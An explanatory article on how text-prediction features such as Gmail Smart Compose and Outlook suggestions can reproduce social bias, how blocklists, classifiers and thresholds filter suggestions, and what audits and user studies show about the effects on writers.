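# Bias in language-model text prediction and the fairness of content sensitivity filters

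## How text prediction works and where filters act

Text prediction is software that suggests the next words, a whole phrase or a reply while someone is writing. A phone keyboard offers a row of likely words, an email program shows the rest of a sentence in grey, a search box lists whole queries, and a code editor fills in the next lines of a program. Most of these features use a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next based on a large body of text. That text contains people's prejudices, so the software can suggest a stereotype that the writer didn't have in mind. Providers respond with filters that withhold some suggestions, but filters also make mistakes. One may let an insult through, or offer nothing to a woman who mentions that she is a lesbian. People also disagree about what is offensive, so every filter depends on someone's judgement.

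### From a half-typed sentence to a suggestion

One such system is Smart Compose, which Google launched in 2018 to complete sentences in Gmail. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes in unusual detail how it works. Suppose a colleague has emailed a quarterly report and the recipient starts to reply, "Thanks for sending the rep".

The software first gathers the context, which includes the typed words, the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the writer's locale. The locale determines whether the model spells "behaviour" with a "u". The model turns words into lists of numbers, averages those for the subject and the previous email, and takes in the averages alongside each typed word. Google's engineers had a design that used the context better, but it was far too slow. According to the *Smart Compose* launch post (Wu, 2018), users notice delays longer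 than about 100 milliseconds, and a year later the team required 90% of requests to finish in under 60 milliseconds. Any filter that runs on every keystroke has to fit within the same time limit.

A filter can act before the model predicts anything. *Performance and Risk Trade-offs for Multi-word Text Prediction at Scale* (Vashishtha, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes a pre-filter that checks the text already typed and, if it flags that text, prevents any prediction. A sentence thanking someone for a report would normally pass, but a pre-filter may also check text well beyond the current sentence. *When does text prediction benefit from additional context?* (Trajanovski, Atalla and colleagues, 2021) describes the production system for Microsoft's Outlook and Teams, which compares the whole message and its context with a large list of words and phrases. A single match stops all further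 suggestions for that message. In the paper's email test, the list ruled out suggestions at 47.42% of the positions where the software might have made one, though long emails have more such positions and so weigh more in this figure. In chat, the share was 5.89% when the check ignored earlier messages and 25.08% when it included the previous five. Microsoft wanted the wider check because the narrow one would miss a reply to something offensive two messages back.

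Next the model assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, in Smart Compose the 50,000 most frequent English words. Since the cursor stands in the middle of a word, the first step considers only words that begin with "rep". Gmail also blends in a small second model, which it trains on the writer's own sent mail:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and in Google's offline tests a value of 0.4 gave the best predictions. In a hypothetical example, if the global model gives "report" a probability of 0.9 and the personal model gives it 0.65, the blended probability is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8.

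The software then builds a phrase using beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial continuations, extends each by its most likely next words, discards the weaker results and repeats. A filter can also act here by dropping offensive words from the search as they come up. A continuation is complete when it reaches sentence punctuation, a special end marker or a maximum length. The predictor in Vashishtha and colleagues' work also stops early when the model's probability falls too low, because a longer prediction is more likely to depart from what the writer meant. In one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, about 85% of one-word predictions matched the real text exactly, compared with 32% of five-word predictions.

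To compare candidates of different lengths, Smart Compose uses a length-normalised log probability as its confidence score. In the usual form, this is the average of the logarithms of the word probabilities:

score = (1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)]

Each probability depends on the context and on the words before it. If "report" has probability 0.8 and a full stop after it has probability 0.3, the candidate "report." has a total probability of 0.24 and a score (the average natural log probability per step) of −0.71. If the longer candidate "report so quickly." has step probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, its total probability is lower, at about 0.22, but it ranks higher because its score is −0.38.

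A suggestion must still clear the trigger threshold, the level of model confidence below which the system shows nothing. The writer sees "report so quickly." with a threshold of −0.5 but no suggestion with a threshold of −0.3. Google sets the threshold according to how often it wants suggestions to appear, and so decides how much to interrupt people. It set separate thresholds for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese so that suggestions would appear about as often as in English, but the suggestions may still differ in quality between languages.

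The post-filter runs last and checks the typed text together with the proposed continuation. A pre-filter cannot do this, because a harmless beginning and a harmless word can be harmful together. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example of "You don't look like a" followed by "Mexican". If the post-filter flags the combination, the system drops the suggestion. Otherwise, the suggestion appears on screen. In Outlook for Windows, the writer can accept it with the Tab or Right arrow key or dismiss it by continuing to type (Microsoft, *Use text predictions in Outlook for Windows*).

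When no suggestion appears, the writer can't tell whether the model's confidence was too low or whether her words or the model's triggered a filter. This makes over-filtering hard to notice from the outside.

### Replies, searches and code

Suggested-reply systems filter much earlier, when the set of possible replies is built. Microsoft's *Assistive AI Makes Replying Easier* describes a system that selects replies from a fixed set instead of writing them. One neural network encodes the incoming message, another encodes each reply in the set, and the system picks the best matches. Microsoft builds the set from hundreds of millions of real replies. It keeps only short, popular ones without personal information, narrows them further with an algorithm that limits what the set can reveal about any individual, and has people remove any that are offensive, inappropriate or biased. Gmail's original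 Smart Reply also chose from a list that people had curated.

A list of this kind reliably blocks slurs but is less effective against replies that are harmless in themselves but wrong for the occasion. Interviews in *I Can't Reply with That* (2021), a study of email reply suggestions, identified replies that were too cheerful, assumed someone's gender or were culturally inappropriate. Email users can edit such a reply before sending it, but in Microsoft's chat version a click sends it immediately.

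Google bases its search predictions largely on searches other people have made, adjusted for language, location, current interest in a topic and the user's own history. Automated systems block predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and staff remove violations that get through, along with close variants. Users can still type the whole query themselves, so the filter limits only what Google suggests.

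Code completion is closer to the email case, except that the context is the surrounding program, often including the lines after the cursor. Word lists from email work poorly for code because, for example, "kill" is an ordinary command for ending a running process.

By 2026, Gmail had largely erased the boundary between picking a reply and writing one. Google's Gemini model now drafts Suggested Replies, which Google describes as matching the tone of the user's past emails and adding details such as flight times. In January 2026, Google also made Help Me Write, which drafts a whole email from an instruction, free for everyone (*Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). Fortune (2026) reported a company figure that 70% of enterprise users of that tool in Docs or Gmail had taken Gemini's suggestion. People once vetted a list of stock replies in advance, but nobody can do that for these drafts, so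 the checks have to run on newly generated text.

Google and Microsoft still offer sentence completion alongside these tools, but with different defaults. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* lists the same five languages as the 2019 paper, and suggestions are on by default once the user has enabled Gmail's smart features. Microsoft turned text prediction off by default in new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web, including for people who were using it, according to its 2025 notice *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook*. In 2026 it extended that default to Word and older versions of Outlook, according to *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook*. Microsoft's stated reason, that some people prefer to write without interruptions, is unrelated to bias.

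### What a filter looks for

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which stops a suggestion or removes a text if it contains any word or phrase on a fixed list. Vashishtha and colleagues say blocklists are easy to build, extend and explain. But blocklists ignore context, so one that includes "black" or "lesbian" because abusers use those words will also block text in which people describe themselves.

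A sensitivity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be offensive, insensitive or about a delicate subject. It learns from examples that people, called annotators, have labeled. Because it processes a whole passage, it can in principle tell "kill the lights" from a threat, but those examples limit how well it can do so.

A guard model is a language model that checks another model's inputs or outputs against a list of harms. The operator writes the list in ordinary sentences and can revise it without collecting new labelled examples. Running a second language model takes time, which matters more for a completion due within a tenth of a second than for a drafted email.

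Whatever the mechanism, someone has to decide what it should catch, and three kinds of text are often confused. *Sensitive* text touches a delicate subject, as in "My father starts chemotherapy on Monday." That sentence hurts nobody, but a breezy continuation could be very hurtful, so a provider may prefer to offer none. *Insensitive* text is likely to hurt or demean someone, even when the subject is ordinary, as in "You use a computer very well for someone your age." *Toxic* text is openly abusive, such as "People like you are vermin." Toxic text is almost always insensitive, but much insensitive text contains no abusive words, and a filter trained on abusive text will tend to miss it.

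In practice the categories overlap, and two filters labelled "sensitive content" can withhold quite different sentences. Vashishtha and colleagues graded texts on a single scale from innocuous through weakly and strongly sensitive to toxic, so "sensitive" in their work means a degree of likely offence. Google's autocomplete policy, by contrast, bars predictions that take a side for or against a politician, even polite ones.

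### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless text that a filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 texts, 50 harmful and 950 harmless, and flags every text whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. This cut-off is separate from the trigger threshold, which applies to the predictor's confidence.

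| Cut-off | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 47 | 3 | 190 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 57 | 893 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 940 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier catches four in five harmful texts and passes 94% of harmless ones. But 57 of the 97 texts it flags are harmless, because harmless texts are so much more common than harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the number of missed harmful texts to 3 but more than triples the false positives. Raising it to 0.8 nearly eliminates false positives but lets half the harmful texts through. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that better separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

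Real systems face the same choice. The makers of Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic comments, recommend a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9. Vashishtha and colleagues chose 0.7 to let through as little offensive text as possible. Providers also have a reason to prefer a low cut-off, since a false negative displays offensive text under the company's name, while a false positive only leaves a blank where a prediction would have been. But a provider that tried only to avoid false negatives would block every prediction, which would make the feature useless.

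The harm from a false positive also depends on where it happens. The writer loses one suggestion if it happens at the post-filter, but she can lose all of them in the Outlook design, where a single listed word turns off suggestions for the rest of the message.

Totals don't show whose texts the filter gets wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 950 harmless texts contain an identity term (a word that names a social group), and that these texts account for 30 of the 57 false positives at the middle cut-off. The filter then wrongly flags 30% of harmless texts that contain an identity term and about 3% of the rest, although its overall false-positive rate is 6%.

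### Demeaning a group and serving it less well

A text prediction system can demean a group by suggesting words that insult or stereotype its members. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example of a predictor that completes "The religion most terrorists follow is" with "Islam". The content itself is harmful, and it can harm Muslims who never use the software, because others may accept the suggestion and send the sentence.

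A system can also give members of one group fewer or poorer suggestions than other people get, even if it never produces an offensive sentence. A predictor may readily complete "My favorite country is" with "the United States" but seldom with "the UAE". This saves typing for someone who means the United States, while someone who means the UAE has to correct the suggestion. Product decisions have the same effect on a larger scale. Smart Compose offers no suggestions to someone writing email in Polish, and Gmail personalises its Suggested Replies only in English and only on eligible plans.

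Filtering out harmful suggestions can also deprive some groups of useful ones more than others. When Google found that Smart Compose guessed people's gender from their occupation, it blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, which affected all users. A blocklist that names only some countries has less even effects. It prevents insults about those countries but also withholds useful suggestions from anyone who writes about them, often the people who live there. Counting offensive suggestions would show only the improvement, so Vashishtha and colleagues also compared how often each group got no prediction in their 2023 filter experiment.

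## How skewed text becomes a skewed suggestion

A language model trained on email learns how often each word appears in a given context. If people writing about investors have used "him" more often than "her", the model gives "him" the higher probability. Up to this point, the model only reflects how people write. The skew grows when the software turns several probabilities into one suggestion.

### Why the likeliest word crowds out the rest

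Suppose that "him" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "her" the other 30%, and that the model has learned these proportions exactly. A feature that shows only its top suggestion, as Smart Compose does, will offer "him" every time, turning a 70–30 split in the text into a 100–0 split in the suggestions. Of 100 people writing in that context, the 30 who mean a woman will get the wrong word. No other single suggestion would be right more often, so a team that tracks only overall accuracy will not detect this skew.

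The software could instead pick a word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. It would then suggest "him" about 70 times out of 100 and "her" about 30 times, as in the training text, but the suggestion would match what the writer meant only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), down from 70%. People who mean a woman would still get the wrong word more often (21 of 30) than people who mean a man (21 of 70).

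With a trigger threshold of 0.8, neither pronoun is likely enough to appear. Thirty people avoid an error and 70 lose a correct suggestion.

| What the software shows | Right for the 70 who mean "him" | Wrong for them | Right for the 30 who mean "her" | Wrong for them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Likeliest word, always | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Random pick in proportion | 49 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| Likeliest word, if at least 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
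| Both words | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The threshold helps only where the split is fairly even. If "her" follows a sentence about a nurse 90% of the time, it passes the 0.8 threshold, and everyone who writes that sentence about a male nurse gets the wrong pronoun. Raising the threshold removes suggestions based on mild stereotypes before those based on strong ones.

Smart Compose's confidence score weakens even this protection, because it averages over all the words in a phrase, so near-certain words can offset a doubtful one. Suppose a writer has typed "Do" and the best continuation is "you want to meet him?", where "him" has a probability of 0.7 and the other four words and the question mark have 0.95 each. The average log probability is −0.10, equivalent to about 0.90 per step, so the phrase passes a threshold of 0.8 (−0.22 on the log scale) although the pronoun alone would not. The same phrase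 with "her", at a probability of 0.3, averages about 0.78 and fails.

Personalisation can weaken or strengthen a stereotyped prediction. Suppose the personal model has a weight of 0.4, which worked best in Google's tests. If a writer's past mail has "her" in this context 90% of the time, the blended probability of "her" is 0.54 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), which makes it more likely than "him". If a writer's past mail has "him" 97% of the time, the blended probability of "him" is 0.81, high enough to show a stereotyped suggestion where the general model alone would have shown none.

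In search, how people react to a suggestion also becomes data for later suggestions. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, recount the case of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president. She took legal action against Google in 2012 because searches for her name produced suggestions related to "escort" and "prostitution". The news coverage led even more people to search for those phrases and click on them.

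### Gmail's ban on gendered pronouns

In January 2018, while Google was testing Smart Compose, a research scientist at the company typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software suggested the follow-up "Do you want to meet him?" even though the message didn't give the investor's gender. Google managers described the incident to Reuters that November, in interviews that appear in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. Chen and colleagues report that, conversely, a sentence about meeting a nurse led to a suggestion with "her".

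The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds. Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, said none proved free of bias or worth the effort, but did not describe them. The obvious options all have problems. Engineers could rebalance the training text so that "him" and "her" follow "investor" equally often, but they would have to do this for every occupation and every other cue to gender, and the skew would remain wherever they missed one. Raising the threshold for showing a suggestion would leave the strongest stereotypes in place. Replacing the pronoun with "them" would suit some writers but misstate what others meant, especially since "them" can also refer to several people.

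So Google blocked every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. Lambert said this affected fewer than 1% of the cases where Smart Compose would otherwise have suggested something. That is a small share, but it includes good suggestions as well as bad ones. For example, the ban removes "her" after "I'll call my sister and ask", where the writer has already stated the gender. Someone who types "I love" can get "you" or "it" but not "him". These are false positives, which Google accepted because it had no reliable way to tell them from guesses. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, said, "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative."

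Google told Mashable that the policy disclosed in the November interviews was already in force when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, so the public probably never saw the investor suggestion. The case is good evidence of what an unfiltered model would have offered, but it doesn't show how users would have reacted. Calvin Lai, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Mashable that the ban left people to make up their own minds and was one way for Google to remain neutral.

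According to Global News, Google applied the ban to Smart Reply as well, and LinkedIn avoided gendered pronouns in its suggested replies. But a suggestion can also assign a gender without using a pronoun. At the time of the interviews, keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman". The problem is larger in the four other languages that Smart Compose later supported. In Spanish, a woman who is tired describes herself as "cansada" and a man as "cansado", so a predictor can get the writer's own gender wrong without suggesting any pronoun. Raghavan acknowledged that the filter has to cover something different in each language.

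It is unclear whether the ban still stands. On its help page for Smart Compose, Google warns that language models can reflect human biases but doesn't mention pronouns. It doesn't appear to have announced whether it kept or dropped the rule. It is also unclear whether the rule ever covered the newer, more detailed replies that Google introduced in *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024). A blanket ban would be much more awkward there than in a completion of a few words, which can usually do without a pronoun. A drafted email of three paragraphs about an investor would have to repeat her name in every sentence or call her "they" throughout.

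### Offering several pronouns

The other solution is to show more than one option. Microsoft's *Android*, an entry in the company's library of design examples, includes a June 2019 screenshot of Android's predictive keyboard offering more than one gender when someone starts a pronoun with "h". By the arithmetic above, this beats every other rule, because all 100 writers find the word they want without the system having to guess the investor's gender.

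Offering alternatives suits a keyboard, which already has a row of suggestions to fill. Smart Compose shows one continuation in grey after the cursor, and a menu of alternatives there would interrupt the writer more than showing no suggestion. Reading the options also takes a moment, which matters when the word is three letters long. The keyboard still has to put one pronoun first. The Android example also doesn't help people who use "they", because it doesn't start with "h". Microsoft uses the screenshot to illustrate a guideline about reducing social bias and reports no test of whether people typed faster or made fewer mistakes.

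For an email product in 2018, the ban was probably the better decision, because it was simple to apply within a few milliseconds and the loss was small. The case for showing alternatives is stronger where people expect a list or where the software can't avoid choosing, as in translation. Global News reports that Google, Alibaba and Microsoft all translated a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a soldier as "he's a soldier", while Amazon's service chose "she", and that AI experts wanted such tools to display several translations.

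### Counting biased suggestions

One employee's test sentence revealed the pronoun problem but couldn't show how common such suggestions were. Researchers have tried to measure this by entering many prompts and classifying the responses. The percentages they report depend heavily on which prompts they chose and what they counted as bias.

In *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022), analysts at DisinfoLab, a research group at the College of William & Mary, compared Google's search predictions with text from GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. They wrote 265 openings of two to five words, such as "Women should" and "Why are black people", and collected 1,645 completions from each system. They judged 43.83% of GPT-3's completions and 30.15% of Google's to be negative about the people named in the opening.

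| Subject of the prompt | Completions from each system | Negative, GPT-3 | Negative, Google |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender | 363 | 55.37% | 41.87% |
| Sexuality | 137 | 60.58% | 45.26% |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 585 | 43.59% | 32.82% |
| Religion | 560 | 32.50% | 16.07% |
| All | 1,645 | 43.83% | 30.15% |

The totals partly reflect the mix of subjects. Religion had the lowest rates and supplied about a third of the completions, while sexuality had the highest and supplied a twelfth. If each subject counted equally, the totals would be about 48% for GPT-3 and 34% for Google. More importantly, few people begin an email or a search with "Why are black people", and such an opening invites a generalisation. The percentages describe what the systems did when someone led them towards a stereotype, and would be much too high as an estimate for everyday typing.

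DisinfoLab also defined "negative" broadly, to include stereotypes, endorsements of violence, and any completion that linked a group to a topic with no intrinsic connection to it. It gives "Can an Arab marry a Christian?" as a borderline example, neutral by one criterion because it asks about a group's practices, but negative by another. Two analysts coded each set separately and settled their differences by discussion, and a third checked for inconsistencies. The coding was careful, but it remains one lab's judgement, and someone with a narrower definition of bias would count fewer of the same completions as negative. An automated sentiment tool could not replace the analysts, since it rated "Why do Asians eat dog" as neutral and a question about how many Russians died in the Second World War as negative.

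DisinfoLab's audit left out prompts for which Google offered no predictions. Google offered predictions for "can women" but not for "can black women", so the audit has no figures for Black women or for most other combinations of identities. Counting each blank as a harmless result would have made Google look less offensive but also less useful, because a person with an ordinary question about Black women got no help.

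The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Google's filter, because GPT-3 not only lacked comparable moderation at the time but also generated new text, whereas Google drew largely on real searches. Some of the detailed results suggest targeted filtering. For Judaism, 47.44% of GPT-3's completions were negative, compared with 10.26% of Google's. Google had changed its autocomplete in 2016 after it suggested "are jews evil". For Arabs, the shares were 88% and 36%, though with only 25 completions from each system. The audit is useful historical evidence that a large model without a filter often continued a leading prompt with a stereotype, and that a heavily filtered product still did so quite often.

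WinoQueer, a benchmark from the University of Southern California, tests models for bias without needing people to judge each output. Goodwin's *Busting Anti-Queer Bias in Text Prediction* describes an early version that Katy Felkner and colleagues presented in 2022. It gives the model pairs of sentences, such as "James held hands with Mary" and "James held hands with Tom", and records which one the model rates as more likely. A model with no overall preference would favour each kind about half the time. BERT, a widely used Google model that predicts missing words, favoured the heterosexual version in a wide variety of contexts.

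Felkner then trained BERT further, separately on each of two collections she had built with LGBT+ keywords, one of news articles and one of more than 2.3 million tweets. The tweets worked better and brought the heterosexual preference down to almost half. Felkner credits the involvement of queer and trans people, whose hashtags she had singled out when she collected the tweets. That is plausible, but tweets also differ from news in other ways, such as being less formal, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of who wrote the text.

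Only a name changes within each pair, so the result is easier to interpret than DisinfoLab's. But the researchers wrote the sentences and chose half as the target. Couples of a man and a woman are more common in ordinary text, so a model could match that text perfectly and still fail. Felkner's target makes sense if the aim is for a man writing about his boyfriend to get help as often as a man writing about his girlfriend. The test also counts a slight preference for one sentence the same as an overwhelming one. This hardly matters for a feature that shows only the top choice, because the slightest preference decides what appears, but it matters a great deal for a feature with a threshold. BERT isn't a keyboard or an email product, so the benchmark measures one part of text prediction, before any threshold or filter.

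Haak and Schaer looked for a pattern that would show up only across many suggestions. Over two days in February 2022, they collected Google's suggestions for the names of 55 leading German politicians. They entered each name, alone and followed by each letter of the alphabet, then entered every suggestion as a new search, repeating this to a depth of eight levels. This recursive method produced 21,407 suggestions, which cleaning reduced to 7,919 unique ones. They dropped one politician, Gerd Müller, because most suggestions were about the footballer of the same name.

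An algorithm sorted the suggestions into political terms, places and personal matters such as "divorce wife". Any difference between groups of politicians counted as bias, on the view that gender or age shouldn't affect what people want to know about a minister. Women's names produced a larger share of political suggestions than men's, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Gender accounted for 7.4% of the variation between politicians, with a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But the analysis also compared politicians by age, party and office across several outcomes. At that limit, about one comparison in 20 will appear significant by chance, so the result is too weak to establish that Google favoured women.

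The results depend heavily on which suggestions an auditor examines. The earlier studies used only the first suggestions for each name, and only single words. Haak and Schaer included longer phrases and gave a suggestion found several searches deep the same weight as one at the top. Most people look only at the top of the list, so the earlier studies may better reflect what a typical user sees. But someone who researches a politician for an hour will come across much of what the recursive method collects.

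Search suggestions also vary by company and country. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, found negative suggestions about all the social groups they examined, and found that the American and Chinese search engines differ in how they suppress or alter queries. We therefore can't assume that a result for one search engine holds for others. All the percentages above describe older systems, and comparable counts from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, particularly for current keyboards and email products.

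### Names that the software treats as mistakes

A predictor can also fail people without suggesting anything about them. The clearest figures concern names in spelling checkers, which, like many predictors, rely on a list of known words. Dyal Chand (2021) examined in a law article how autocorrect treats names that don't look Anglo. In 2024 a British campaign called I Am Not A Typo ran 13,532 names of children in England and Wales through Microsoft Word's UK English dictionary, which flagged 5,492 of them, or 41%. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) reports that the dictionary flagged 42% of the names parents gave in Northern Ireland in 2022, including more than half of the boys' names.

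These percentages count each name once, however many children have it, so 41% of names doesn't mean 41% of children. The dictionary flagged popular names much less often. Cambrian News reports that it flagged seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names and six of the 100 most common boys' names. But popularity doesn't explain everything. Word marked Esmae as a possible error, although parents gave that name to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, and accepted Nigel, which only 36 boys received in the same period. The dictionary's makers evidently started from an older stock of names.

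The campaign also surveyed the public, and I Am Not A Typo (2025) reported that 41% of UK adults, or 22.6 million people, had seen software change their name or mark it as incorrect. Microsoft then added hundreds of names to the dictionary, using official birth records as a guide, and improved the rules that recognise likely names missing from the list. According to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*, the share in the campaign's earlier test fell to 2% when the campaign repeated it. The campaign has an interest in announcing a success, but it had no reason to flatter Microsoft, and a drop that large is hard to dismiss. The change covers Microsoft's desktop applications, and the campaign says many other platforms still fall short.

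Smart Compose avoids this inequality as a side effect of how Google prepares its data. Chen and colleagues replaced personal names in the training email with a placeholder, so the shared model doesn't learn to favor Nigel over Esmae. The personal model can then learn the names a writer uses often. But the placeholder may have made the pronoun problem harder, because it also removes the clue to gender in a sentence such as "I am meeting Sarah, an investor".

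### Smaller languages and dialects

Adding missing names can fix a dictionary, but supporting a language takes much more text. Google had about 8 billion English messages for Smart Compose, 4 billion in Spanish, 2 billion each in French and Portuguese, and 1 billion in Italian. It used one shared model for the four languages other than English, mainly because one model is easier to maintain than four. Chen and colleagues measured how often suggestions exactly matched what the writer went on to type. Compared with a separate word-based model for each language, the shared model lowered this rate from 75.90% to 71.73% for Spanish and from 70.50% to 67.48% for Italian. The rate fell by about one point for French and rose by more than three for Portuguese. A decision about maintenance therefore made the product worse for some languages and better for another, without involving any offensive suggestions.

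Languages with few speakers are much worse off. *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (2026) notes that designers typically build mobile keyboards around larger languages, and reviews earlier attempts to serve smaller ones. One keyboard for Livonian, a nearly extinct language of Latvia, took its predictions from a Finnish–Livonian dictionary. This gave it a reasonable vocabulary despite the shortage of Livonian text, but it could suggest only the dictionary form of each word, so writers had to add any endings. Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, has long words made of many parts, and no list could hold every complete word. Researchers therefore built a system that completes a word up to the next boundary between parts.

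Dialects are harder to serve in one respect, since the software treats them as part of a larger language. In African American English, "she be working late" means that she usually works late. Suppose that in the pooled training text "is" follows "she" in such sentences 90% of the time and "be" 5%. The software will offer "is" to everyone, just as it offered "him". Personalisation may not help. Even if a writer always uses "be" here, giving her own usage a weight of 0.4 raises the probability of "be" to only 0.43 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05), against 0.54 for "is", so the software would still suggest "is" however long she had used it.

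Those numbers are invented, because published measurements of prediction quality by dialect are very hard to find. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) reports interviews in which researchers asked Black users whether the developers of autocorrect had considered how Black people write, and whether any of its features excluded them. Such interviews can uncover problems that an engineer wouldn't think to test, but they can't give an error rate. The nearest recent measurement comes from a Johns Hopkins study, reported by Dunham (2026) in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. That may well be relevant to tools that draft whole emails, but it doesn't show that a keyboard predicts women's next words less accurately.

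A fairly simple, direct test would be to collect messages from speakers of two dialects, feed them to the same predictor one word at a time, and record how often a suggestion appears and how often it matches the next word. Researchers would need both figures because a predictor that has low confidence on a dialect will often fall below the threshold for showing a suggestion, but the few suggestions it does show may be as accurate as those shown to other speakers.

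## What biased suggestions do to writers

A writer can ignore any suggestion, so a count of biased suggestions doesn't show how much bias reaches the finished text. Suppose someone types "Our new manager is" and the system suggests "too emotional". She may accept the suggestion. She may reject it but go on to discuss the manager's temper, which she hadn't planned to mention. Or the suggestion may lower her opinion of the manager, whatever she writes. Researchers can find accepted words in keystroke logs, look for borrowed ideas in the text people typed themselves, and survey their opinions afterwards.

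### Shorter and more predictable text

Even suggestions that nobody has slanted change what people write. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to write "specific and accurate" captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always shown, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model's confidence passed a threshold. The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. This test depends only on the text, so they could apply it to captions written without suggestions too.

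With suggestions on, people wrote shorter captions with fewer unpredictable words. For example, they tended to write "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". They also typed faster, although fast typists gained less. Since everyone wrote under all three conditions, differences between people can't explain the result. The system shows the likeliest words and leaves out less likely ones, and some of that narrowing carried over into the text. Losing a detail about baseball is minor, but suggestions presumably also steer writers away from words that mark their dialect or background.

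### How a suggestion becomes the writer's idea

Longer suggestions can supply arguments as well as words. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word.

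Another 500 people then judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. Dividing this by the standard deviation, 0.58, gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium.

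Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions that help them finish quickly, and haste explains part of the effect. People who took less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked more closely at what happens between the pause and the next sentence. They gave 19 people the same kind of task and interviewed them straight afterwards while replaying each session on screen. Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say, but these participants described stopping to read the suggestion, deciding whether they agreed with it, and then adapting it to their own experience. Deciding whether you agree with a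 statement is easier than working out what you think, and people will agree with many statements they would never have thought of making. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's favourable suggestions and wrote a rebuttal, so the assistant still influenced what that participant wrote about. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

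The researchers also sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the posts that people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about that topic by 3.97, and the odds of writing about it in one's own words by 1.65. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would mention bullying without seeing a suggestion about it, these figures imply that about 50% would mention it after seeing one, and about 29% would mention it in text they typed themselves.

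These figures probably overstate the influence, because the software continues what the writer has already typed, so someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about it. Comparing the two assistants gives more reliable evidence, since the researchers assigned writers to them at random. People with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

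The assistant didn't save much time either. On average, people accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Reading and judging the suggestions took up most of the time they saved by typing less.

### Opinions after the writing is done

People may write something convenient without believing it, so Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed their participants after the task. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the writing. The experiment covered only one topic. The researchers also hadn't asked for participants' views beforehand, so they could compare groups but not track how individuals changed.

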